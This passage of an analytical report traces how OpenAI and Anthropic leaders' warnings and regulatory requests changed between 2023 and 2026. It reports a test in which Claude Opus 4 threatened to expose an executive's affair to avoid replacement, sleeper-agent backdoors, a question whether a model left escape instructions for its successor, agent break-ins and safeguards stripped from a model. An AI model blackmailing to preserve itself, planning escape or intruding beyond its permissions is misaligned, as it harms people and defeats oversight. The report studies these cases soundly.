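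- Companies and governments would report and classify incidents quickly, so that others could learn from a failure before a worse one.
- Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts would share new vulnerabilities and threats through secure channels.

He said each government could decide how to put the standards into its own law. He also said the standards should not entrench established companies and should work for developers of both open and closed models.

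Altman also said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken literally, the first statement would rule out most frontier training, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The training rule is easier to apply, but its effect depends on who decides whether the case is strong enough. If the company decides, the rule adds little to what OpenAI could already do. Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, as Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

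Altman agreed with Bengio that OpenAI was not trapped in a race. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he said the company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. That makes it harder for OpenAI to blame its competitors if it later releases something dangerous.

### What Amodei and Delangue said

Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do. He also wanted common testing standards for misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) adds that he proposed a way to report serious incidents.

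Most countries have already promised not to develop biological weapons, under a convention that opened for signature in 1972. A ban on using AI to make them would repeat that promise. Verification would be newer and harder, since the convention has no formal system for checking that members comply. Amodei's request also covers the danger of a private group using a model to make a weapon, which a promise between states cannot remove. Preventing that would require governments to control what companies release and how well they protect their models.

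Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that the problem was bigger than any one company. He also said Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks. That could be true, but it only compares Anthropic with its competitors, and Anthropic had just disclosed break-ins of its own. The claim also promoted Anthropic to governments that might buy its products.

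Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, which another company's AI had attacked. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The company had relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

This complicates the case for safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss hacking may hinder an attacker but also refuse to help the victim. Delangue had a commercial interest in making this point, since Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models openly, but he was describing his company's own experience. The tests Altman and Amodei proposed would need to measure the harm safeguards do to victims seeking help, as well as the danger the models pose.

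### How the permanent members replied

Britain accepted the warning most fully. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the executives were telling governments that they could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He said Britain would use its 2027 leadership of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards. He also wanted governments to ensure that AI companies were transparent, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

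Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age. He said AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and create a global system to govern AI.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global attempts to regulate AI.

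China supported global governance but was mostly concerned about American dominance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and against forcing countries to take sides. He wanted more cooperation on open-source models, which Chinese companies often release. He also called for public regulation and oversight of technology companies, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

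Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI, but said each state should set its own controls. He also wanted international talks to be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would leave little room for companies and give any state a veto.

These replies show that believing in a danger does not settle what to do about it. Miliband cited the executives' warnings as a reason for global rules. In his reported remarks, Kratsios did not deny that people might lose control of AI, but he argued that new global rules were the wrong response. His tone was milder than the 2025 US statement's, which had treated existential risk as an ideological fixation, but US policy had not changed.

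### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | Clark, 2023 | Bengio and Choi, 2025 | Altman and Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest claim | AI could threaten peace, security and global stability | Loss of control could put humanity at risk (Bengio) | AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (Amodei) |
| Main requests | Public investment in testing | Safety research, verification, wider access | Common standards, incident reporting, no AI-built biological weapons |
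| Recent evidence before the Council | General progress in AI | An international scientific report | Break-ins by the companies' own agents |

The claims became much more severe, but the speakers may already have believed them in 2023. A week after Clark's speech, Amodei wrote in his Senate testimony that a powerful enough system without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole. Altman had signed the statement on extinction that May. Anthropic could have given the Council the same warning in 2023, but Clark chose to talk about testing and corporate power.

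Altman and Amodei's requests in 2026 were broader and more precise than Clark's. Clark had asked for better tests in general, whereas Altman and Amodei said what the tests should look for and what governments should do with the results. They still gave no capability threshold or deadline, and in the speeches as reported they did not say which institution should run the system. Their requests were also harder to meet, because common standards and verification require countries to agree. Any government with enough money and expertise could have followed Clark's advice on its own.

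Both companies sent more senior people in 2026. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, but Altman and Amodei ran their companies and could make promises for them. Both men promised to slow down if safety required it, though nobody at the Council could enforce the promises. They had called for a slower pace earlier that month, and both companies had released new models in the week before they spoke.

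### What a briefing can achieve without American support

Under the UN Charter, the Council can adopt a substantive resolution only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. As a permanent member, the United States can therefore block a binding decision on AI by itself, even if the other 14 members accept the warnings. Both companies are also based in the United States, so its government is the one best placed to regulate them.

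The Council faces obstacles besides the veto. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council was designed for threats from identifiable actors whose conduct others can trace. AI incidents often involve private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. In the Hugging Face case, an American company's software attacked another company during a test that went wrong, and no state had ordered the attack. The Council can impose binding measures only after it finds a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and it has barely worked out when an AI incident would qualify.

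The same analysis finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated AI body or a new agenda item. It recommends that the Council adapt its existing tools, for example by holding regular briefings on AI and asking its current expert groups to monitor violations that involve technology.

It also argues that the debates themselves are useful. When governments keep endorsing an idea such as "meaningful human control", they make the opposite position harder to defend and may gradually help create customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they accept as legally required. Altman's and Amodei's speeches do not count towards such law, but replies such as Miliband's might.

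This is a slow and uncertain way to get what the executives wanted. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it, and the United States has now objected at two sessions in a row. General agreement on human control would also do little to settle which tests a model must pass before release. Barrot called the session the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible, though the American replies give little support for calling it irreversible.

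A briefing is more useful to governments that already want to act. Miliband could tell other countries that the people building AI systems had asked for rules, and Britain could take the argument to the G20, where no country has the formal veto that some have on the Council. France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) outside the UN, less than seven weeks after the session.

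OpenAI and Anthropic can meet some of the requests without the Council. They can publish prompt accounts of incidents, warn the organisations affected and give foreign governments' testers access to their models, as long as American law allows it. On the day of the session, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told journalists in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June, Reuters reported. The News International reported in a headline the next day that Australia had learned of it only months later.

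## How did their message change after 2023?

OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for less in 2025 than they had in 2023. Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release could be disastrous, and Anthropic's witnesses spoke mainly about competition with China. In September 2026, after both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI asked for mandatory rules and both chief executives called for slower development.

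### Voluntary agreements in 2024

Altman did not testify to Congress in 2024. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary safety agreements. OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May. In August, Anthropic agreed to let NIST test its models before release. OpenAI had a similar partnership with NIST's AI Safety Institute.

These agreements were much weaker than the companies' 2023 proposals, under which the government could have stopped a model's release. Officials could learn what a model could do but had no power to act on it. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told Congress that Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its systems.

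### Altman's testimony in May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, wanted Congress to take the same "light touch" with AI that it had taken with the early internet. The other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, so the panel had no independent critic like Marcus.

Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, covered safety in one short paragraph. He wrote that AI's new abilities would also create new risks, and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly. Most of the statement was about the benefits of AI, the need for more chips and energy, and the importance of American-led AI prevailing over an authoritarian version. It did not propose an agency, a licence or a mandatory test. In 2023, Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times, according to Goldman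 (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

The clearest reversal came when Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The table compares his positions at the two hearings.

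| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A government licence and required tests for the most capable models | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Who writes the standards | A new federal agency | Industry first; a government body could adopt them later |
| NIST's role | None in his three-part plan | "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." |
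| Outside checks | Mandatory audits by independent experts | Outside testing is critical; praised a voluntary partnership with government |
| Pace | No fixed pause, but OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for over six months | Not "in anyone's interest for us to slow down" |
| China | A possible cost of a new agency | A central reason to avoid burdensome rules |

Altman wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. He also wanted a single light-touch federal framework, because he thought complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be very difficult.

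Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) says in its introductory summary that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. This overstates his answer, since Cruz had asked about government approval. Altman told another senator that outside testers had found many things for OpenAI to improve. But he had reversed his position on licensing, which is a form of prior approval. He could have told Cruz that licensing only the most dangerous models was different from the heavy-handed system in the question, but he did not.

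Altman explained his caution to Schatz by saying that, "as I have learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. His most concrete example was the European Union, where he said a long process before release left users months behind people elsewhere. His example is evidence that regulation has a downside, but he did not say whether the European checks had prevented any harm.

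Few senators were asking for licences by then. Graham had suggested a licensing agency himself in 2023, but Schatz, a Democrat, now said he did not think anyone even on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval. Because the licensing proposal had lost much of its support on the committee, Altman dropped it easily and with little criticism from senators.

Altman also had less to say about manipulation, which had been one of his greatest concerns in 2023. Senator Roger Wicker asked him in writing whether the law should ban superhuman persuasion by AI. Altman did not say whether he would support one, but answered that OpenAI's systems had robust guardrails and that an assistant's goal was "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The risks he raised unprompted at the hearing were people's growing reliance on AI for emotional support and the privacy of what they tell it.

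### Anthropic's testimony in 2025

Clark testified to the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2025. The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025).

Clark's main points were that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to make the technology safe. He thought companies might be able to build powerful AI, which he described as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by late 2026 or early 2027.

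Clark's most striking evidence came from an experiment with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers had it work as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it with another system. The emails also revealed that the executive was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark said the situation was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in the real world. He added that models from every major AI lab had behaved similarly in tests.

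Clark concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The experiment does not support the first half of that claim, because if models from every major lab behaved this way, American companies had not yet solved the problem either. When Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the experiment, Clark said that safety testing might reduce the risk. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied, according to *Congress asks better questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

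Clark's written testimony gave much more detail than Amodei's had in 2023. Anthropic had tested two versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on tasks related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. The newer version scored about 22 out of 100, compared with about 50 for a Claude model released that February and over 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.

By this measure, Anthropic's own model would be by far the more dangerous without restraints. Clark argued that Anthropic had added restraints and DeepSeek mostly had not. Of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning, the newer R1 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13, or about half. These tests did not measure how much the models would help real attackers.

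Anthropic, like OpenAI, had dropped its most demanding request. In 2023, Amodei had wanted a law to stop companies from releasing models that failed safety tests. In his written testimony, Clark asked Congress to fund more federal testing and praised voluntary agreements, but did not ask for a power to block releases. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and faster government adoption of AI, including by making it easier to buy from AI labs.

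Clark acknowledged that some dangers are hard to detect, citing Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour. He said this showed "a need for trust in AI model developers". The research could equally support more outside scrutiny, because a company might also miss such behaviour in its own model.

Anthropic's testimony that December focused more on China. On 2 December, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, spoke to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. His main argument, in *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025), was that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly to extend the American lead.

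In November, Anthropic had published a report on a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI against companies and government institutions, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Unlike the blackmail experiment, which had shown what a model might do in an invented situation, this campaign had real attackers and targets. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify about it on 17 December, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* (2025). Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared before two of the committee's subcommittees instead.

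### From light touch to slowing down in 2026

OpenAI still opposed government approval of models in early June 2026. Altman urged lawmakers to reject it and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Clark had made a similar request a year earlier for NIST, which is part of that department.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 29 July, Altman met lawmakers in Washington and told reporters he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reported that the breach was among the subjects of his meetings. He had already asked for a single federal framework in May 2025.

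On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold public hearings on the summer's AI security incidents. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about what caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and which rules would prevent a repeat. In their letter, they also blamed Congress, saying it had "completely failed to respond to the threats posed by AI development".

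Casar's office sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. The two letters contained 23 questions, which the Democrats wanted answered by 24 August, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked OpenAI, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, but because they were in the minority, they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena.

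In early September, AI company insiders, including researchers at Anthropic, publicly warned that AI posed an existential threat. Common Dreams' *This Is an Emergency* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring such warnings. The researchers did not run the companies, so they could not promise to slow development, but their warnings showed that fear of catastrophe extended beyond chief executives' speeches.

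On 10 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning. The company wanted required testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 14 weeks, OpenAI had gone from opposing approval before release to supporting some kind of mandatory check.

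A gate may still be weaker than the licence Altman proposed in 2023. It might only require a company to complete certain tests, with the company or an outside assessor judging the results instead of the government. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan for third-party safety reviews, which were also part of Altman's original proposal.

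Amodei then called for slower development. According to an Associated Press story in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would have to use that time to improve alignment, the methods for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In 2023, he had raised a possible slowdown only in his written testimony.

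Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but he distinguished "pacing" from stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). This was consistent with his opposition in 2023 to a fixed pause, but harder to reconcile with his statement to senators in May 2025 that slowing down was in nobody's interest.

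ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) pointed out that both companies were still developing more advanced models when their leaders made these calls. The calls could still have been sincere, since a company can slow down without stopping. But their sincerity is hard to check, because outsiders do not know how fast the companies would otherwise have gone.

### What explains the changes?

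New evidence about the dangers cannot explain why Altman wanted weaker rules in 2025. In 2023, he said licensing was for models approaching AGI. By May 2025, he was confident that developers would reach AGI before President Donald Trump's term ended in January 2029, so by his earlier reasoning the time for licensing was getting closer. He may have learned more about the drawbacks of regulation, as he told Schatz, but he did not tell the committee that the dangers had turned out to be smaller.

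The evidence fits the 2026 change much better. OpenAI opposed approval in June, its models attacked another company in July, and OpenAI asked for mandatory checks in September. The breach embarrassed OpenAI, so the company also had a reason to show that it was responding. Public pressure was growing too, so the dates alone cannot establish whether OpenAI sincerely changed its mind or was trying to limit the political damage.

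Trump's return to office in January 2025 probably affected what both companies said that year. OpenAI's Altman said he was "very inspired" by Cruz's opening remarks, which had attacked the Biden administration's approach to AI. Anthropic's Clark credited Trump's first term with starting the chip controls, and his colleague Chhabra said Biden had not been decisive enough. By September 2026, the companies' leaders were publicly disagreeing with Trump, who was still president and, according to ABC News, still calling fears about AI a "hoax". His return to office therefore cannot explain the later change in their message.

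Altman and Amodei both mentioned competition with China in 2023, but the subject became more urgent after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Altman told Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", and Clark estimated that R1 had been about six months behind. OpenAI made the argument again in a February 2026 letter to the House China committee about the stakes for "American-Led, Democratic AI". Mahmood's *Congressional Testimony* (2026) cites the letter.

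Altman used the Chinese threat to argue for light regulation and more infrastructure, while Anthropic used it to argue for chip controls and government testing. By late September 2026, the chief executives of both companies wanted slower development and talks between the United States and China on AI guardrails. China was still competing, so their view of how to respond must have changed.

Each company's 2025 requests also suited its business. When Altman testified, ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was working on Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Rules that delayed releases or construction would have been expensive. He admitted to "talking my book a little bit" when he said American companies needed to win with their products, but added that he really believed it.

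Anthropic had similar interests. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and easier procurement would help it sell to the government, whose intelligence agencies were already using its Claude Gov models. But in September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China or other restricted regions. It therefore turned away possible customers itself, as well as recommending restrictions that would burden others.

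Commercial interest explains the 2026 calls less well, because slowing development could cost both companies revenue. OpenAI may still have had a business reason to want clear national rules. The June order against Anthropic's two newest models had shown that officials could disrupt a release even without a licensing law, and a company might prefer tests it can plan for to a sudden order.

The new administration, concern about China and commercial interest together explain most of what the companies said in 2025. The break-ins best explain the timing of OpenAI's change in 2026. Amodei's position changed less, since he had already written in 2023 that development might have to slow down.

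### Where the companies diverged

The companies differed most in 2025 in how much they told Congress about the dangers of AI. Altman gave the subject one paragraph, while Clark described the blackmail experiment at a hearing on beating China. That autumn, the White House criticized Anthropic's public warnings. Kirsten Martin of Carnegie Mellon University said in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* (2025) that when one major company says it would accept regulation, the others look selfish.

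They also stressed different things about chips. Altman wanted "the whole world on the U.S. stack", from American chips to services such as ChatGPT. In written answers, he supported export controls that balanced innovation and safety. Chhabra agreed that the United States should spread its technology among allies, but he wanted strict controls on China and opposed selling it advanced chips, even ones somewhat less powerful than the best.

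By September 2026, OpenAI was no longer more reluctant than Anthropic on federal legislation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Altman had earlier argued for a light touch.

### Testimony and the next Congress

Altman's last known testimony to Congress was in May 2025, and Amodei's was in July 2023. Their speeches to the UN Security Council in September 2026 were not the sworn testimony that Casar's group wanted.

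Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate on 3 January 2027, after winning the November elections. They will then be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue, with AI companies as one category.

The plans announced in late November were mainly about the chipmaker Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of the company and the Commerce Department, and several senators wanted answers about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. These inquiries could occupy much of the new committees' early attention. But Democrats will no longer need Johnson's permission to question Altman and Amodei, and a committee could ask them to explain, under oath, why their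 advice to Congress changed.

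## What is said in closed briefings, and who can check it?

Altman and Amodei have rarely testified to Congress, but since 2023 they and their colleagues have briefed officials in private. The public knows about these meetings mainly from participants, company press offices and journalists' unnamed sources. Where a public version of the same message exists, the private and public warnings mostly match, though the emphasis and proposed remedies vary more.

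### The White House meeting in May 2023

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google at the White House. President Joe Biden dropped in and told them their work had enormous potential and enormous danger. The White House's published summary listed three subjects: companies' openness about their systems, how to test those systems, and how to protect them from attackers.

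The summary gives the government's side but does not record what Altman or Amodei said about the dangers, and it mentions no demonstration. Altman told reporters afterwards that the participants were "surprisingly on the same page". Twelve days later he proposed AI licensing to the Senate, but outsiders cannot tell whether he had already raised it with Harris.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

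Schumer and three other senators held nine closed forums that autumn, on subjects from elections to national security, and invited all their colleagues. In their later policy roadmap, published on a U.S. Senate website, they wrote that they wanted experts to challenge one another candidly.

The first forum, on 13 September, lasted three hours. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2023). Each speaker had three minutes. Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke about risks to human existence, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing. This account comes from one attendee, whom Fortune (2023) did not name because of the forum's rules. The attendee also described broad support for independent assessments of AI systems.

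Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. That included both Krishna and the supporters of licensing, so the show of hands did not reveal the main disagreement, which was over what the role should be. IBM seems to have taken the same position in private and in public, since Montgomery had opposed a new agency at the public hearing in May.

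Guests could rebut each other at the forum. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the technology critic Tristan Harris said his team had cheaply removed the safeguards from a Meta model and obtained instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online. Senators needed test results to judge whether the model gave more help than existing sources, and a three-minute speech could not supply them.

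Hawley stayed away and called the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". Other senators also argued that the executives should testify in public. But Capps, who took part in a later forum, told Fortune (2023) that the senators were well informed and asked surprisingly strong questions. Participants told VentureBeat that about 20 senators and 60 staff members attended at least part of the second forum.

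### Private warnings about Mythos

The 2026 briefings on AI and hacking were more specific. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials in late March that its then-unreleased model, Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios relied on unnamed sources, but other evidence soon supported its report.

Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about its Mythos model. In the draft, which CNN quoted, the company wrote that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that it expected a wave of models that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. An unnamed Anthropic official then confirmed to The Hill that the company had briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before releasing it to outsiders. Cyber Daily's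 *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Clark confirmed under his own name that Anthropic had briefed the administration.

The private warning and the draft therefore had much the same content. Clark was calmer in public. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he had described Mythos as ahead of the curve but not a "special model". The private and public statements are compatible, because Anthropic also expected other models to catch up. But an official who had heard that Mythos was far ahead of its competitors might have drawn a different conclusion from someone who had heard only Clark's public remarks.

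Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details secret. By mid-April, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software, and 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws.

A private briefing also lets a company admit that its product is dangerous without alarming customers or investors. Anthropic still took a commercial risk, because officials who believed its warning might restrict its sales. But the warning was also an advertisement for the model's capabilities, and the government was a potential customer as well as a potential regulator. Officials could not tell from the warning alone whether Anthropic was motivated more by concern about the danger or by interest in sales.

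People outside the briefings received the message second-hand. In April, California's emergency services office warned organisations about Mythos in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal OES, 2026). For part of its description, the office cited what Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, reported Anthropic had said. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said federal technology managers also lacked clear White House guidance on how to obtain and use the model.

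Less is publicly known about OpenAI's private briefings on its models' hacking abilities. When Altman met lawmakers in July, he also had to explain the Hugging Face break-in.

### What officials saw Mythos do

In June, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee. Staff told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts, and it did, then fixed the flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino told Punchbowl News, as quoted in The News International's *It's scary* (2026). The demonstration also covered how to kidnap a lawmaker, according to Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026), which drew on the same Punchbowl report.

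Garbarino had better evidence than a verbal warning, but Anthropic chose the task and the conditions. An independent security expert in the room could have asked whether the bank was a mock-up, how often the model failed, and whether older models or ordinary hacking tools could do the same. Garbarino would have needed those answers to judge the danger.

US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on the government's own systems, but public accounts of the result differ. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed official later said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found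 vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

Finding a vulnerability is much less alarming than using it to break into a system. Warner may have exaggerated what Rudd told him, or the official may have played down an embarrassing result. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public could not determine which account was accurate, even though the government had run the test.

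More than 100 security specialists and industry leaders wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They were asking the government to lift its June restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. But many said they regularly used other models for security work, so they could compare Mythos with those models, which a demonstration of Mythos alone did not do. In April, some researchers had told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear how much the new models raised the chance of a catastrophic attack.

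Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, disagreed, calling Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us", according to MeriTalk. His statement is on the record, unlike most accounts of the briefings, but he presented no test results with it.

Anthropic's September threat report (Anthropic, 2026) later described actual misuse in some detail. The cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026, and all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the danger of AI developing exploits at scale was real, but that AI's help across all stages of an attack was the more pronounced risk. The March warning had focused on a single powerful model.

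A private conversation has also worked against Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say he was worried that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's best models. The next day, the government issued the directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline. Anthropic said the concern did not justify the restrictions. If Jassy had raised it at a public hearing, Anthropic could have answered him before officials acted.

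### The G7 lunch

Five days later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian. Trump attended with Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) counted 11 chief executives and said the talks lasted more than two hours. Reports describe speeches and discussion but no demonstration of a model.

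OpenAI supplied much of the public record. It released excerpts from Altman's remarks, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, briefed reporters. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* quotes a line from the excerpts, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Anthropic declined to comment, and CNBC's Nicol-Schwarz (2026) learned of Amodei's proposals from people who were not authorised to discuss them.

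*AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (Manthorpe, 2026) gave the fullest account of how the three men differed, based partly on unnamed sources. The table combines it with Nicol-Schwarz's report.

| | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left | Systems of "astonishing power" in a year or two | AI better than humans at everything in one to two years | Three to five years |
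| Proposed arrangement | An international forum to set testing standards and assess risks | A US-led coalition of democracies | A US-led technical standards body, backed by leading labs |
| Main concern in the design | Broad access once guardrails exist; no concentration of power | Controlled access to models; chip trade that excludes China | Standards that could change every quarter |

All three agreed that governments had to act quickly, and they focused on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Their remedies differed. Amodei wanted the coalition to "isolate common adversaries" such as China, while Altman said "we must err toward human liberty" and that everyone on earth should benefit.

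OpenAI's accounts make this split look smaller. Altman's released remarks called for cooperation "among nations", but Lehane told reporters that the United States would lead the process and democratic countries would take part. He said shared standards could help those countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This plan is fairly close to Amodei's coalition, but without the explicit aim of isolating China.

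Politico's account, based on five attendees and one participant's notes, also stressed unity against China, while Manthorpe's stressed disagreement. Both may be accurate, because people can agree on standards and still disagree about who should have the technology. But a company that wants to look cooperative and a source who wants to expose a dispute will pick out different parts of a two-hour conversation, and there is no published transcript to check their accounts against.

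A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared long written proposals by the three executives and found "remarkably similar prescriptions". The executives seemed to agree more in these public documents than they had in their private remarks. Their views may have converged, or their differences may have been easier to see when they were competing to persuade the same leaders.

Amodei's message also changed with his audience. In September, he asked the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, for common testing standards and a ban on using AI to build biological weapons. Reports of the speech do not include a call to isolate China. Anthropic had not hidden its views, since its witnesses had publicly asked Congress for strict chip controls. The break-ins that summer may also have made cooperation with China seem more urgent. Still, a diplomat who heard only the UN speech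 would have had an incomplete idea of what Amodei wanted.

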